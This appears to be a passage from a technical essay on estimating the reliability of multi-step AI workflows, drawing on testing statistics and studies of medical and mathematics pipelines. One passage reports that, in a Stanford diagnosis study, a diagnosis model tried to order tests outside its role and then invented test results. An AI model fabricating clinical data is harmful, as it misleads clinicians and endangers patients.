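Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two successes. In their example, a single coin toss decides whether each step succeeds. The pair succeeds half the time if both steps need heads, and never if one needs heads and the other tails. Multiplying the two steps' separate success rates gives a quarter in both cases.

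When the same cases tend to be hard for both steps, $\rho$ is positive and the product is too low. Lin and colleagues found this in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, where the product of the step rates understated the actual success rate for both models they tested at every length beyond a few steps. In chains of questions, they found a positive correlation in only one of four conditions, and the evidence for it was weak. Assuming independence therefore probably makes the product rule's estimate a little too low, if anything.

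Multiplying the wrong rates is a more serious mistake. As with the three layers of the care-home robot, the success rate of the whole, $R$, is exactly a product of conditional rates:

$$R = q_1\,q_2\cdots q_{10}$$

Each $q_t$ is the success rate of step $t$ on the inputs it receives in use, given that all the earlier steps succeeded. In the chest-pain workflow, $q_1$ is 1 as judged by the summariser's own test, and $q_2$ is 0.76, not 0.95.

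To measure $q_t$, a tester has to run all the earlier steps, keep the cases in which they all succeeded, and test step $t$ on their output. Lin and colleagues point out that such cases become rare in long workflows. A tester who has reached a late step has also run most of the workflow already and may as well judge its final results.

These calculations also treat every failure as final, but later steps sometimes repair earlier errors. Suppose the first of two steps is right 95% of the time. The second is right 99% of the time when its input is correct, and still reaches the right result from half of the wrong inputs. The whole is then right in about 96.6% of cases (0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.5). This is higher than the product of the two step scores, 94.1%, and also higher than the first step's own 95%, so the ceiling from the counting argument no longer holds. Testing the second step only on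 correct inputs can't measure how often it repairs wrong ones.

### How many tests a claim needs

So far the 99% has been a true rate, but a tester has only a finite number of results. If a workflow succeeds with probability $R$, it passes $n$ tests in a row with probability $R^n$. Since $0.99^{299}$ is just under 0.05, a workflow with a success rate below 99% has less than a 5% chance of passing 299 tests in a row. A tester who sees 299 end-to-end runs without a failure can therefore claim at least 99% reliability with 95% confidence.

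Mechanical and electrical engineers often use this approach, and *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) applies it to software that answers yes or no. The paper warns that choosing the classifier's threshold after seeing the results can make the reliability estimate too optimistic. The test is also hard to pass, since even a workflow with a true reliability of 99.5%, well above the standard, has only a 22% chance of 299 clean runs.

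Now suppose nobody runs the whole workflow, but testers run each of the ten steps 299 times on representative inputs and see no failures. If the steps have success rates $r_1$ to $r_{10}$, the chance of this clean record is

$$r_1^{299}\,r_2^{299}\cdots r_{10}^{299} = (r_1r_2\cdots r_{10})^{299}$$

If the steps fail independently in use, the workflow's reliability is the product in brackets. The calculation is then the same as before, and the separate tests support the same claim as 299 end-to-end runs, a lower limit of 99.003% on reliability. This makes sense because 299 end-to-end runs also run each step 299 times.

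Dropping the assumption that the steps fail independently barely changes the result. The workflow's failure rate can't exceed the sum of the steps' failure rates. The largest sum that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record is 1.001%, which occurs when all ten steps have the same failure rate. The lower limit on the workflow's success rate is therefore about 98.999%.

The analysis has to treat the ten records together, though. If a tester instead calculates a separate bound for each step and then combines them, reaching 99% for the whole requires a bound of 99.9% on each step. Each bound also needs 99.5% confidence, so that the ten chances of error add up to no more than 5%. That takes about 5,300 clean tests per step, nearly 18 times as many as the joint analysis. Separate bounds require more tests because they allow for all ten steps being as bad as their records permit at the same time,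 even though ten steps that bad would almost certainly have produced at least one failure.

*Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability* (Li, 2026) compares joint analysis with separate bounds for a system of two components in series, where one passed all six of its tests and the other all eight. At 90% confidence, the joint analysis gives a lower limit of 68.1% on the system's reliability, while the separate bounds give only 41.7%. The joint limit is $0.1^{1/6}$, so it depends only on the component with fewer tests. Similarly, if nine steps of a ten-step workflow each passed all 10,000 of their tests and the tenth passed all 30, the joint limit at 95% confidence is only 90.5%.

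When some tests fail, usually no such simple formula exists, and software has to search for the lowest system reliability compatible with the results. Li shows that stopping this search early can overstate the limit. In the two-component example, an unfinished search might return 72.25%.

For steps in series, representative inputs therefore matter much more than independence. Dropping the assumption of independence lowers the limit by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. But if one of the ten steps, like the chest-pain tool, keeps only 80% of its tested accuracy on the inputs it receives in use, a workflow that looked 99% reliable is only about 79% reliable. More tests on the prepared inputs would not reveal this, however many were run. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) indicates in its subtitle that measured losses can be larger, with pipelines losing up to 40 accuracy points at their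 own interfaces.

### When errors lead to unfamiliar inputs

A step's mistakes can also put untested inputs into the workflow. The standard theory comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert. Recordings of a good driver mostly show the car in the middle of the road. If a program that learned to steer from them drifts to the edge, it has few examples to copy, so it is more likely to make another mistake.

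Ross and Bagnell proved a bound on this effect in 2010, and *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates it and builds on it. Suppose the learner errs at an average rate $\varepsilon$ in the situations that the expert meets, and each of $T$ steps incurs a loss between 0 and 1. The learner's total loss can then exceed the expert's by up to $T^2\varepsilon$. The bound is tight because in some problems the extra loss grows with the square of the number of steps.

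Suppose a program has a 1% chance of making its first mistake at each step, and gets every step after that mistake wrong. The expected number of mistakes is about 0.53 over ten steps and about 37 over a hundred. If mistakes did not lead to further mistakes, the expected numbers would be 0.1 and 1.

The chance of a ten-step run with no mistakes is 90.4% whether or not errors compound. If a single error ruins the result, compounding makes no difference to the success rate. Compounding matters when later steps might have repaired the damage, or when a result with one error is much less harmful than a result with 37. A certificate that gives only a success rate would not show that difference.

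Ross and colleagues also prove that the extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$ if $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches. Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the remaining steps if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to $T$. If recovery is impossible, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is no better than before.

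DAgger is a training method for lowering a learner's error rate in the situations its own actions lead to. It lets the learner act, asks an expert what the learner should have done in each situation it reached, and adds the answers to the training data. The learner then retrains, and the cycle repeats. A tester can apply this idea to a workflow by running the earlier steps and asking an expert for the right response to each output, including the bad ones. The original theoretical guarantees cover the worst case, and *Learning When to Stop* (2026) notes that later theory has identified settings in which the guarantees do not depend on the number of steps.

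Language models can show a similar effect. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. On each turn, a model had to look up one word and add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model in this experiment had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A constant accuracy of 95.5% per turn would produce about that failure rate. Models were also much more accurate at looking up and at adding when the researchers tested each operation separately.

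To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were on turn 100. Very large models were almost perfect after an error-free history, but errors still made them less accurate. Thinking models, which reason at length before they answer, did not show the effect even when every earlier answer was wrong. The problem therefore seems to affect mainly models that answer directly, at least on this simple task. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarises earlier work reporting that models do not recover after taking a wrong turn in ordinary conversation.

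### When one step checks another

Correlation between two steps' failures matters far more when one step is there to catch the other's errors, as when two checkers miss the same ones. If each step fails 1% of the time, perfect correlation adds 0.99 percentage points to the chance that both succeed and the same amount to the chance that both fail. A workflow that needs both steps to succeed therefore improves slightly, from 98.01% to 99% success. When one step checks the other, the workflow fails only if both do, so its failure rate rises a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1%.

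Suppose a writing model makes an error in 5% of documents, and a checking model missed 10% of errors in its own test. If the checker misses the same share of the writing model's errors, 0.5% of documents will have an undetected error. But the test may have used planted errors, or errors from a different model. If the checker misses 60% of this writing model's errors, the figure is 3%, six times as high. The AI judges that Fox and colleagues tested were much better at catching added facts than omissions, so a writing model that mostly omits things could easily produce such a gap.

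The best-known test of whether separately built programs fail independently is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Engineers had proposed running several versions of a program side by side and taking a majority vote. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

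The programs were individually very good. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their separate failure rates if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed together. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and some were natural mistakes to make. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student forgot that when three points lie on a straight line, two of them can be on the same side of the third or on opposite sides.

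Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had studied one small application, and that several versions might still be more reliable than one, though by less than independence would predict. Proponents of the method attacked the experiment, and the pair defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very high reliabilities that life-critical software needs. The question has become practical again because, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) observes, language models make extra versions of a program inexpensive to produce.

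Language models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions on another. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Picking at random among the wrong answers would give 33% and 13%. Random picking is a low baseline, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others, but a checker that chooses the same wrong answer as the writer will miss the error whatever the reason.

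When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company. More accurate models also shared wrong answers more often, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and other shared features. In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and their errors were again correlated. Using one model's answers to grade the others overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, because shared mistakes were marked as correct. Upgrading both the writer and the checker may therefore reduce the number of errors while making the remaining ones harder for the checker to catch.

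Choosing a checker from a different family of models helps only a little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs drawn from 15 open models judge the same true and false claims. In one comparison, which read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims within families and 8.9% across them, and with another way of reading the verdicts the share was slightly higher across families. By the formula for two steps, if two models wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims, both will accept 0.5% if their errors are independent, about 2.2% if the correlation is 0.26, and about 2.9% if it is 0.36.

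Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that doesn't require an answer key. The tester gives both models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. The rate at which this happens is a lower bound on the rate of shared errors. The true rate can be much higher because the check only detects inconsistency, and two models that accept the false claim and reject the true one are consistent.

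It is better to test the checker on errors the writer actually makes. The checker has to catch 29 out of 29 of these errors to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 10% of them. If the writer errs in 5% of documents, experts need to read about 580 documents to find 29 errors.

Checkers can also damage correct work. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, gives a formula for a step that succeeds with probability $p$ before checking:

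$$p' = p(1-fb) + (1-p)\,c\,r$$

The checker catches a share $c$ of errors, and the system repairs a share $r$ of those. The checker also raises false alarms on a share $f$ of correct outputs, and the system spoils a share $b$ of those flagged outputs by trying to correct them. In a company's evaluation of its own product on 400 spreadsheet tasks, Dastidar estimated that $c$ was about 0.20 and $r$ about 0.75, and saw no damage from false alarms. With those values, checking would raise the overall success rate of a ten-step workflow with 95% accuracy per step from 60% to about 65%. At 99% per step, the checker would do net harm if it spoiled more than about 1.5 correct outputs in a thousand. The checking loop fixed six tasks when a small model trained for the job did the comparing, but only two when the model that had edited the spreadsheet checked its own work. These counts are small and come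 from a vendor, but they fit the broader evidence on shared errors.

### Measuring an interaction

The smallest experiment that can reveal an interaction effect tests two versions of one step with two versions of another. If $Y_{ab}$ is the workflow's accuracy with version $a$ of the first step and version $b$ of the second, the interaction is a difference of differences:

$$I = (Y_{11} - Y_{01}) - (Y_{10} - Y_{00})$$

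In the chest-pain example, accuracy falls from 95% to 76% only when a tool that reads a blank as "not examined" receives summaries, so the interaction is (76 − 95) − (95 − 95), or −19 points.

An interaction is harder to detect than a main effect, which is the average effect of changing one step. Suppose a tester divides $N$ cases equally among the four combinations, and results vary from case to case with variance $\sigma^2$. The estimated main effect is the difference between the averages of two halves of the data, so its variance is $4\sigma^2/N$. The estimated interaction combines the averages of four quarters, so its variance is $16\sigma^2/N$. Detecting an interaction therefore takes four times as many cases as detecting a main effect of the same size. For a workflow that is about 95% accurate, a tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting a two-percentage-point effect at the usual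 5% significance level needs about 3,700 cases for a main effect and 14,900 for an interaction.

Interactions are often smaller than main effects, which makes them even harder to detect. Estimating an interaction half the size of a main effect takes 16 times as many cases as estimating the main effect (*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, 2023). *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* gives sample sizes for clinical trials that follow the same pattern: 664 patients to detect an interaction of 0.6 standard deviations, 2,656 for 0.3, and 10,624 for 0.15. Unlike clinical researchers, software testers can run all four combinations on the same cases. Differences in difficulty between cases then largely cancel out, so both main effects and interactions take fewer cases to estimate.

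### Choosing among 512 workflows

With eight candidate models for each of three roles, there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible workflows. Running 299 tests on each would take about 153,000 runs. Software testers often avoid testing every combination by making sure that every pair of options appears together in at least one test. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, explains that one or two particular settings are enough to trigger most software failures. In one NASA application, a single setting triggered 67% of the failures, and tests of all pairs would have caught 93%.

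With eight models available for each of the three roles, 192 pairs of models in different roles are possible, and 64 workflows can cover them all. The tester numbers the models 0 to 7, tries every combination in the first two roles, and fills the third with the model whose number is the sum of the other two, subtracting 8 if the sum is 8 or more. Every pair then occurs exactly once, and 448 of the 512 possible workflows remain untested.

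Pairwise tests can easily miss a fault that needs three particular models together. If only one of the 512 workflows has such a fault, there is a one in eight chance that it is among the 64 tested. Kuhn and colleagues warn that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% of bugs or more, and they recommend covering larger combinations in critical software. In the systems they reviewed, combinations of four to six settings were enough to trigger every failure. With only three roles, however, covering every combination of three means testing all 512 workflows.

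The method also suits ordinary software better than language models. A faulty combination of settings in a conventional program usually fails every time, so one test may be enough to find it. Two badly matched models may lower accuracy by a few points, which takes hundreds of runs per pair to detect. Since each pair occurs in only one of the 64 workflows, a poor score could be due to the third model instead. Researchers have used covering tests to vary the inputs to deep-learning systems, but *TestifAI* (2026) points out that these methods aim for diversity and coverage and do not model how interactions affect a system's behaviour.

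A certificate covers one named workflow, so a tester can use results from the 64 tested workflows to narrow the choice and then run 299 new end-to-end tests on the winner. The new tests matter because the winner's earlier score may be partly luck. Testing the 64 offers little protection if someone later replaces a model, because changing any one model in a tested workflow always produces one of the 448 untested ones.

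## Experiments on pipelines without people

An experimenter can measure how joining steps affects accuracy by keeping the steps and changing the handovers, or by keeping the handovers and changing the models that do the steps. *The Decomposition Tax* changes the handovers in workflows that solve mathematics problems, while Bedi and colleagues changed the models in workflows that diagnose patients from hospital records. Software does all the work in both, so the combiner plays no part.

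### The same steps with a different handover

In the main mathematics workflow, one model solves a problem in four steps. The first step lists the quantities in the problem and the question, a later one writes out the arithmetic, and the last gives the answer in a fixed format. In one version, each step after the first reads only the previous step's output, while in the other it also reads the original problem. The model, its instructions and the limit on its output stay the same, so the gap in accuracy between the two versions is the accuracy lost when later steps can't read the original problem.

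The experiments used 21 open models from nine organisations, with 1 to 24 billion parameters. Each comparison used 200 problems from either GSM-Hard, a benchmark of word problems, or MATH-500, a benchmark of competition problems. Google's Gemma 3 12B had the largest loss, 40.5 percentage points. It solved 55.5% of the MATH-500 problems when every step could see the problem, and 15.0% when only the first step could. Of the 20 models that ran the main workflow under the standard settings, 17 had a loss clearly above zero on MATH-500 and 16 on GSM-Hard.

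Repeating the problem also makes each prompt longer, and the extra length might help by itself. The researchers tested this with a placebo on three models, using GSM-Hard. They replaced all of the problem's words, or all but one, with underscores and kept the layout. This added at least 60% as much text as the real problem did, yet accuracy fell by half a point or one point on all three models. The later steps lacked the problem's content, and they needed nearly all of it. Including half of the words recovered almost none of the lost accuracy, and including three-quarters recovered between 15% and 40% of it.

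A test of the first step alone could easily have missed this. Suppose a problem says that Ann has 13 apples, three more than twice as many as Ben, and asks how many Ben has. A model told to list the numerical quantities and the question can write "13, 3, 2; Ben's apples". This output follows the instructions but leaves out how the numbers are related, which the next step needs.

The researchers measured how much such instructions matter in a three-step workflow. They varied whether the first step also had to keep "every relationship stated between them", and whether it wrote prose or a list. These are Gemma 3 12B's losses on MATH-500, in percentage points:

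| What the first step keeps | Written as prose | Written as a list |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities, question and relationships | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Quantities and question only | 11.5 | 36.5 |

Changing one step's instruction therefore raised the loss from 4.5 to 36.5 points. Leaving out the relationships adds 7 points on its own, and writing a list adds 2.5, so the loss would be 14 points if the two effects simply added up. The interaction, calculated as a difference of differences, is

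$$(36.5 - 11.5) - (7.0 - 4.5) = 22.5$$

points, more than twice the two separate effects together. *The Decomposition Tax* reports 11.25 because it uses a convention that halves the difference.

Gemma 3 12B is an extreme case, though. The same calculation gives an average of 11 points across nine models, and 5.5, 6 and −1 for the three newest. Much of the loss also depended on vocabulary. Removing the mathematical terms from the instructions reduced the loss with the bare list by 11.5 to 35 points for each of the seven models that had such a loss. The most dependable result is that, when the first step wrote a list, asking it to keep the relationships reduced the loss on MATH-500 for all nine models.

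### Where it helps to show the problem again

The researchers tested showing the problem to only one later step in a workflow that loses information between its second and third steps. Showing it to the third step worked better than showing it to the second for all seven models, on both benchmarks. With Gemma 3 12B on MATH-500, showing the problem to every step gained 25 points, showing it to the third step alone gained 23.5, and showing it to the second alone lost 2.5. The second step might seem the better choice because everything after it depends on it, but its instructions still require it to pass on a condensed version, however much information it has.

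A more ambitious prediction failed. The researchers had proposed that a step's instructions would show whether a thin handover would harm it. They expected harm to a step told to output only an arithmetic expression, but not to a step free to reason for itself. They fixed this prediction before running a new workflow that contained both kinds of step. The step that was free to reason lost more on all four models. With Gemma 3 12B, it lost 46 points, while the expression-only step lost 9.

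This makes the second premise, known pathways, harder to satisfy than in the chest-pain example, where reading the two designs was enough to find the fault. Here the researchers knew every instruction and every handover and still picked the wrong step, so examining a handover sometimes requires running it.

These experiments mostly tested small models on mathematics, which is a narrow base for conclusions about hospitals. A single call that gave the model the whole problem usually did best, reaching 79.5% with Gemma 3 12B. On the main workflow, even the version with the problem restored at every step beat a single call in only 17 of 104 comparisons, so splitting the work was the wrong choice for most of these problems. The loss was also smaller in the four clean comparisons outside mathematics, which covered only two models. The thin version passes on only the previous step's output, while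 many real workflows pass on more.

The experiments can show that the missing content caused the loss, because nothing else changed. Skill at the task did not prevent it. Gemma 4 12B, one of the newest models in the set, solved 86.5% of MATH-500 in a single call and still lost 37 points to thin handovers. A certificate for such a workflow would violate the first premise if the testers had given every step the full problem. It would violate the fourth if they had checked only that the list was accurate, because an accurate list may not be enough to solve the problem.

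### Longer chains and damaged evidence

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, found a related loss outside mathematics, in much newer models. Liu built 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one condition, a single agent played a game eight times and kept its whole history. In another, a chain of eight agents played once each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. All six models learned less in the chain. After eight rounds, the chain had learned about as much as the single agent had after four.

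Most of the damage came from summarising summaries. When each writer could consult the full record but still passed on only 300 characters, the chain recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where the loss was largest. The 300-character limit was not the main obstacle, since the rules of every game fit within it and a model given the rules at that length reached the goal 95.8% of the time. An agent that inherited the complete record did as well as one that had played every round, so changing agents did no harm. A step test that compares one note with what its writer saw would miss the damage from repeated summarising, because each note can fairly summarise what its writer saw even when the writer saw too little.

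Restrictions can also weaken when a step rewords them. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tracked instructions meant to stop a workflow from going ahead. The restriction stayed in force in all 120 runs where the next step received it directly, but lost its force in 43.7% of the 600 runs where the handover rephrased it, for instance by summarising it.

Sometimes the main effect of an incomplete handover is extra work. In *Handoff Debt* (2026), coding agents took over half-finished programming jobs. Agents that received some record of their predecessor's work needed 43% to 59% fewer actions than agents that received only the files. An agent with only the files can still work out what happened by reading them and rerunning the tests, whereas the later steps in the mathematics workflow had no other source for the missing information.

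In *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, Rahman (2026) deliberately damaged evidence drawn from 60 consumer complaints about financial companies. A model called GLM-5.2 made a decision on each case, audited it, and then ran an escalation step meant to correct errors. Each case went through this process four times, with evidence that was intact, over-compressed, incomplete or contradictory, for a total of 720 calls.

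The outputs became better formed as the evidence got worse. Between 42% and 52% of outputs at each step had the required format when the evidence was intact, compared with between 72% and 85% when it was over-compressed. Software that checked only the format would therefore have rated the damaged cases higher, even though the success rate fell to zero at every step under all three kinds of damage.

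That zero is weak evidence of failure because an output counted as successful only if it had the right format and the model itself returned a positive judgement of validity. A model that correctly withheld that judgement on damaged evidence would also have scored zero. The audit step reported damage in all 141 of its well-formed outputs on damaged cases, although it also gave false assurance in six of them. The escalation step recovered none of its 112, but it had little to recover from because it read only damaged evidence. No independent person judged the outcomes, and the model is a weak baseline because it gets the format wrong about half the time on intact evidence.

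The result about format doesn't depend on those judgements, and it is relevant to the fourth premise. Many developers check that each step's output has the right fields, because the next program will crash otherwise. This check is useful, but passing it is no evidence that the next step has what it needs.

### A team of the best-scoring models

Bedi and colleagues at Stanford varied the models but kept the same handover scheme. They used the records of 2,400 patients who had come to an emergency department with abdominal pain. Each patient had appendicitis, pancreatitis, an inflamed gallbladder or diverticulitis (inflammation of small pouches in the bowel wall). In the three-step workflow, one model requested examinations, laboratory tests and scans; a second labelled the laboratory values as high, normal or low; and a third ranked the possible diagnoses.

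The researchers set aside 20 cases for writing prompts and divided the rest into two halves of 1,190. On the first half, each of eight models did the whole job alone, and the researchers scored it on each step. They then put the best model for each step into one team:

- For gathering information, they took the share of guideline-recommended examinations and tests that a model covered and divided it by the average number of tests it requested. A model also had to cover more than half of the recommendations. GPT-4o won with a ratio of 0.107.
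- For labelling laboratory values, GPT-4.1 won with 85.4% correct.
- For diagnosis, Gemini 2.0 Flash won with 78.0% correct.

The team of winners named the right condition first in 67.7% of cases on the held-out half. Only two of the other 25 multi-agent systems the researchers ran did worse. The best system, which used Gemini 2.0 Flash for gathering and labelling and GPT-4o for diagnosing, reached 77.4%. Gemini 2.0 Flash working alone reached 75.6%.

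The comparison slightly overstates the best team's performance, because the researchers chose that team using the same held-out results. But the team of winners scored about seven points below the median for teams built from only one or two different models, so luck in the best team's score cannot explain the gap.

The team of winners also invented test results in 13.9% of cases, compared with 0.4% for the best team. When the diagnosis model had too little information, it tried to order more tests, which its role did not allow, and then made up the results. In 174 cases the best team was right and the team of winners was wrong. Invented results accounted for 81 of these and insufficient information for 63.

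### Did the combination cause the loss?

Bedi and colleagues attribute the loss to poor compatibility between the models, not to deficiencies in the individual components. Their results suggest a simpler explanation for much of it, that the model chosen for its gathering score was a poor gatherer. Across all 34 systems, including the eight single models, this score had no detectable relation to diagnostic accuracy (the rank correlation was −0.057, where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one). Because the score divides by the number of tests, a model can raise it by stopping early. That saves money but can leave the next model without the scan it needs.

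GPT-4o also gathered less when gathering was its only job. When it did the whole job alone on the first half of the data, it covered 64% of the recommended items. In the seven teams where it gathered for others, it covered 45% or 46%, which would have disqualified it under the researchers' rule. Those seven teams all scored below 72%, while all 15 teams in which Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 or o3-mini did the gathering scored above it.

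If compatibility were the main problem, GPT-4o would be a much worse gatherer with some partners than with others. Four of the teams allow a direct check, because they combine two gatherers with the same two pairs of models for the remaining steps:

| Gatherer | GPT-4o labels and diagnoses | GPT-4.1 labels, Gemini 2.0 Flash diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.2% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4o | 71.0% | 67.7% |

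The bottom right team is the team of winners. Using GPT-4o instead of Claude as the gatherer lowers the score by 5.2 points with one pair and 5.5 with the other. The interaction is therefore about 0.3 points, far too small to distinguish from zero on 1,190 cases. With Llama 3.3 in Claude's place, the interaction is still less than one point. In these comparisons, the team of winners did badly because it had a weak gatherer and a weak pair for the remaining steps, and the two losses were roughly additive.

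The diagnosis score had a different flaw. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 78% using information it had gathered itself, and when working alone on the held-out half, it covered 67% of the recommended items, against GPT-4o's 52%. Its diagnosis score therefore partly reflected good gathering. When both models diagnosed from information that Gemini 2.0 Flash had gathered and labelled, GPT-4o was right in 77.4% of cases and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 75.9%, so the selection rule had picked the weaker diagnostician.

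The gathering score violates the fourth premise because covering the guidelines efficiently does not guarantee an accurate diagnosis. The diagnosis score violates the first because, in the pipeline, the model received information from another model and could no longer order its own tests.

The invented results might still involve a real interaction, but Bedi and colleagues compare the rates for only two teams, which differ in all three roles. Gemini 2.0 Flash may invent results only when a gatherer gives it too little information, or GPT-4o might have done the same in its place. Finding out would require counting invented results in teams that differ in one role at a time.

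The study also reports that teams of three different models had a lower median accuracy, 71.2%, and suggests that models from different families communicate badly. But GPT-4o was the gatherer in four of those six teams, so the lower accuracy may be due to the choice of gatherer rather than the mixing of models.

The step scores are still untrustworthy, because a hospital that bought the three winners would have ended up with one of the worst systems in the study. But which test would have helped depends on the explanation. If the models were incompatible, only tests of whole teams could reveal it. If the gathering score was at fault, a better step test might have been enough, such as measuring how often a fixed diagnosis model gets the right answer from the information each candidate gathers.

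The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the best current ones are far more capable, so 13.9% is not an estimate of how often a system built today would invent test results. The flaw in the selection applies to newer models too, because a score that rewards stopping early will favour models that do so.

### Why other studies favour teams

Several later studies compare teams of agents with single models and reach conflicting conclusions, and much of the conflict comes from how they divide the work. Most also don't report separate scores for the steps, so they can show whether a team is better than one model but not whether the step scores could have predicted the team's accuracy.

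Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?*, found that mixing models from different companies helped. They had three AI doctors discuss each case under an AI supervisor. Every doctor saw the whole case and conversation, and gave its own ranked list of diagnoses. On a collection of rare-disease cases, a team of o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet ranked the right diagnosis first in 39.3% of cases, compared with 37.6% for the best single model and 36.6% for the best team built from one company's model. The mixed team had the right diagnosis in its top ten in 61.4% of cases, compared with 56.4% and 57.1% respectively.

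The gains in the top ten are more convincing than the gains in first place. On 165 difficult cases from medical journals, the mixed team's lead over the best single-company team was one case, 60 to 59. The supervisor may also explain some of the benefit of teamwork. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone was right on 20.0% of those cases and three copies of it reached 33.9%, but their supervisor was o4-mini, which reached 32.1% alone. However, the mixed team kept its lead on 40 rare-disease cases when Yuan and colleagues changed the supervisor.

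No doctor in this panel depends on another's summary of the patient, so a summary that lacks detail can't do the damage it did in the mathematics workflow. The members do the same job in parallel, and the result depends on whether they make the same mistakes, as with a writer and its checker. In the Stanford workflow, each model had a different job, and no other model repeated the information gathering if it went badly. Variety among the models can therefore help a panel while doing nothing for a chain.

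A panel can still go wrong in ways that its members' scores do not predict. On three of the four sets of cases, a simpler system was right and the mixed team wrong in about 7% to 14% of cases. Yuan and colleagues describe members with the correct diagnosis giving way to a majority that agreed on a wrong one. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) and other analyses of agents' discussion logs have catalogued failures of this kind. The third premise is the weak point here, because a panel's accuracy depends on which cases its members get wrong together and on who gives way.

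Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026) report a much larger advantage for teams in *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*. They gave AI systems batches of 5 to 80 separate tasks. The tasks were finding research abstracts, extracting fields from discharge notes and calculating doses. In one design, a single agent received the whole batch at once. In the other, a coordinator gave each task to its own worker, which had one tool. With five tasks, the workers got 90.6% right and the single agent 73.1%. With 80 tasks, the figures were 65.3% and 16.6%.

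The workers never used one another's results, so this experiment measures the effect of crowding many tasks into one conversation and does not test a chain of handovers. The single agent handled up to 80 unrelated tasks in one growing conversation, and with two of the four models, several of the largest batches returned no usable answer. With GPT-4.1-mini, both designs scored 96% on batches of five tasks, and a gap appeared only as the batches grew. Mount Sinai's *Orchestrated Multi-Agent AI Systems Outperforms Single Agents in Health Care* presents the finding as a sign that coordinated teams are the future of AI in hospitals. The study itself is much more cautious and states that its tasks do not represent free-form summarisation or medical reasoning.

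Pooled accuracy fell by 25 points as the batch grew from 5 tasks to 80, even though each worker saw only its own task and should have done equally well at either size. The loss probably arose where the coordinator handed out tasks or collected answers. Testing one worker on one task would not have predicted it.

Simpler designs have fared better at predicting deaths in intensive care. *When Teamwork Fails*, an analysis from the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, tested established kinds of agent team on this task, using several types of patient data. As the designs became more complex, they grew disproportionately sensitive to disturbances in their inputs. This is a reason for caution about the first premise when certifying a workflow, because inputs slightly unlike the test set could harm an elaborate team's performance more than a single model's. *AgentRx* also found that single agents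 predicted clinical risks better than simple teams did.

The choice of comparison can reverse such a verdict. *Role-Specialized Mixture-of-Agents with Open-Weight LLMs for Clinical Prediction* (2026) credits its gain in predicting deaths to the division into roles. It used the F1 score, which is higher when a model finds more of the patients who die and raises fewer false alarms. A team of large models scored 54.4, and a single large model with the same reference material and examples of similar patients scored 52.8. But the single model scored 58.3 without either. The team coped better with the extra material, but leaving it out produced the highest F1 score of the three.

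Whether a team of agents outperforms a single agent also depends on the task outside medicine. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), a team without a central coordinator did 9.2% better than a single agent at navigating websites, where several agents can search at once. On planning tasks, where each decision limits the next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. All the systems had the same computing budget, and teams spent part of theirs on coordination.

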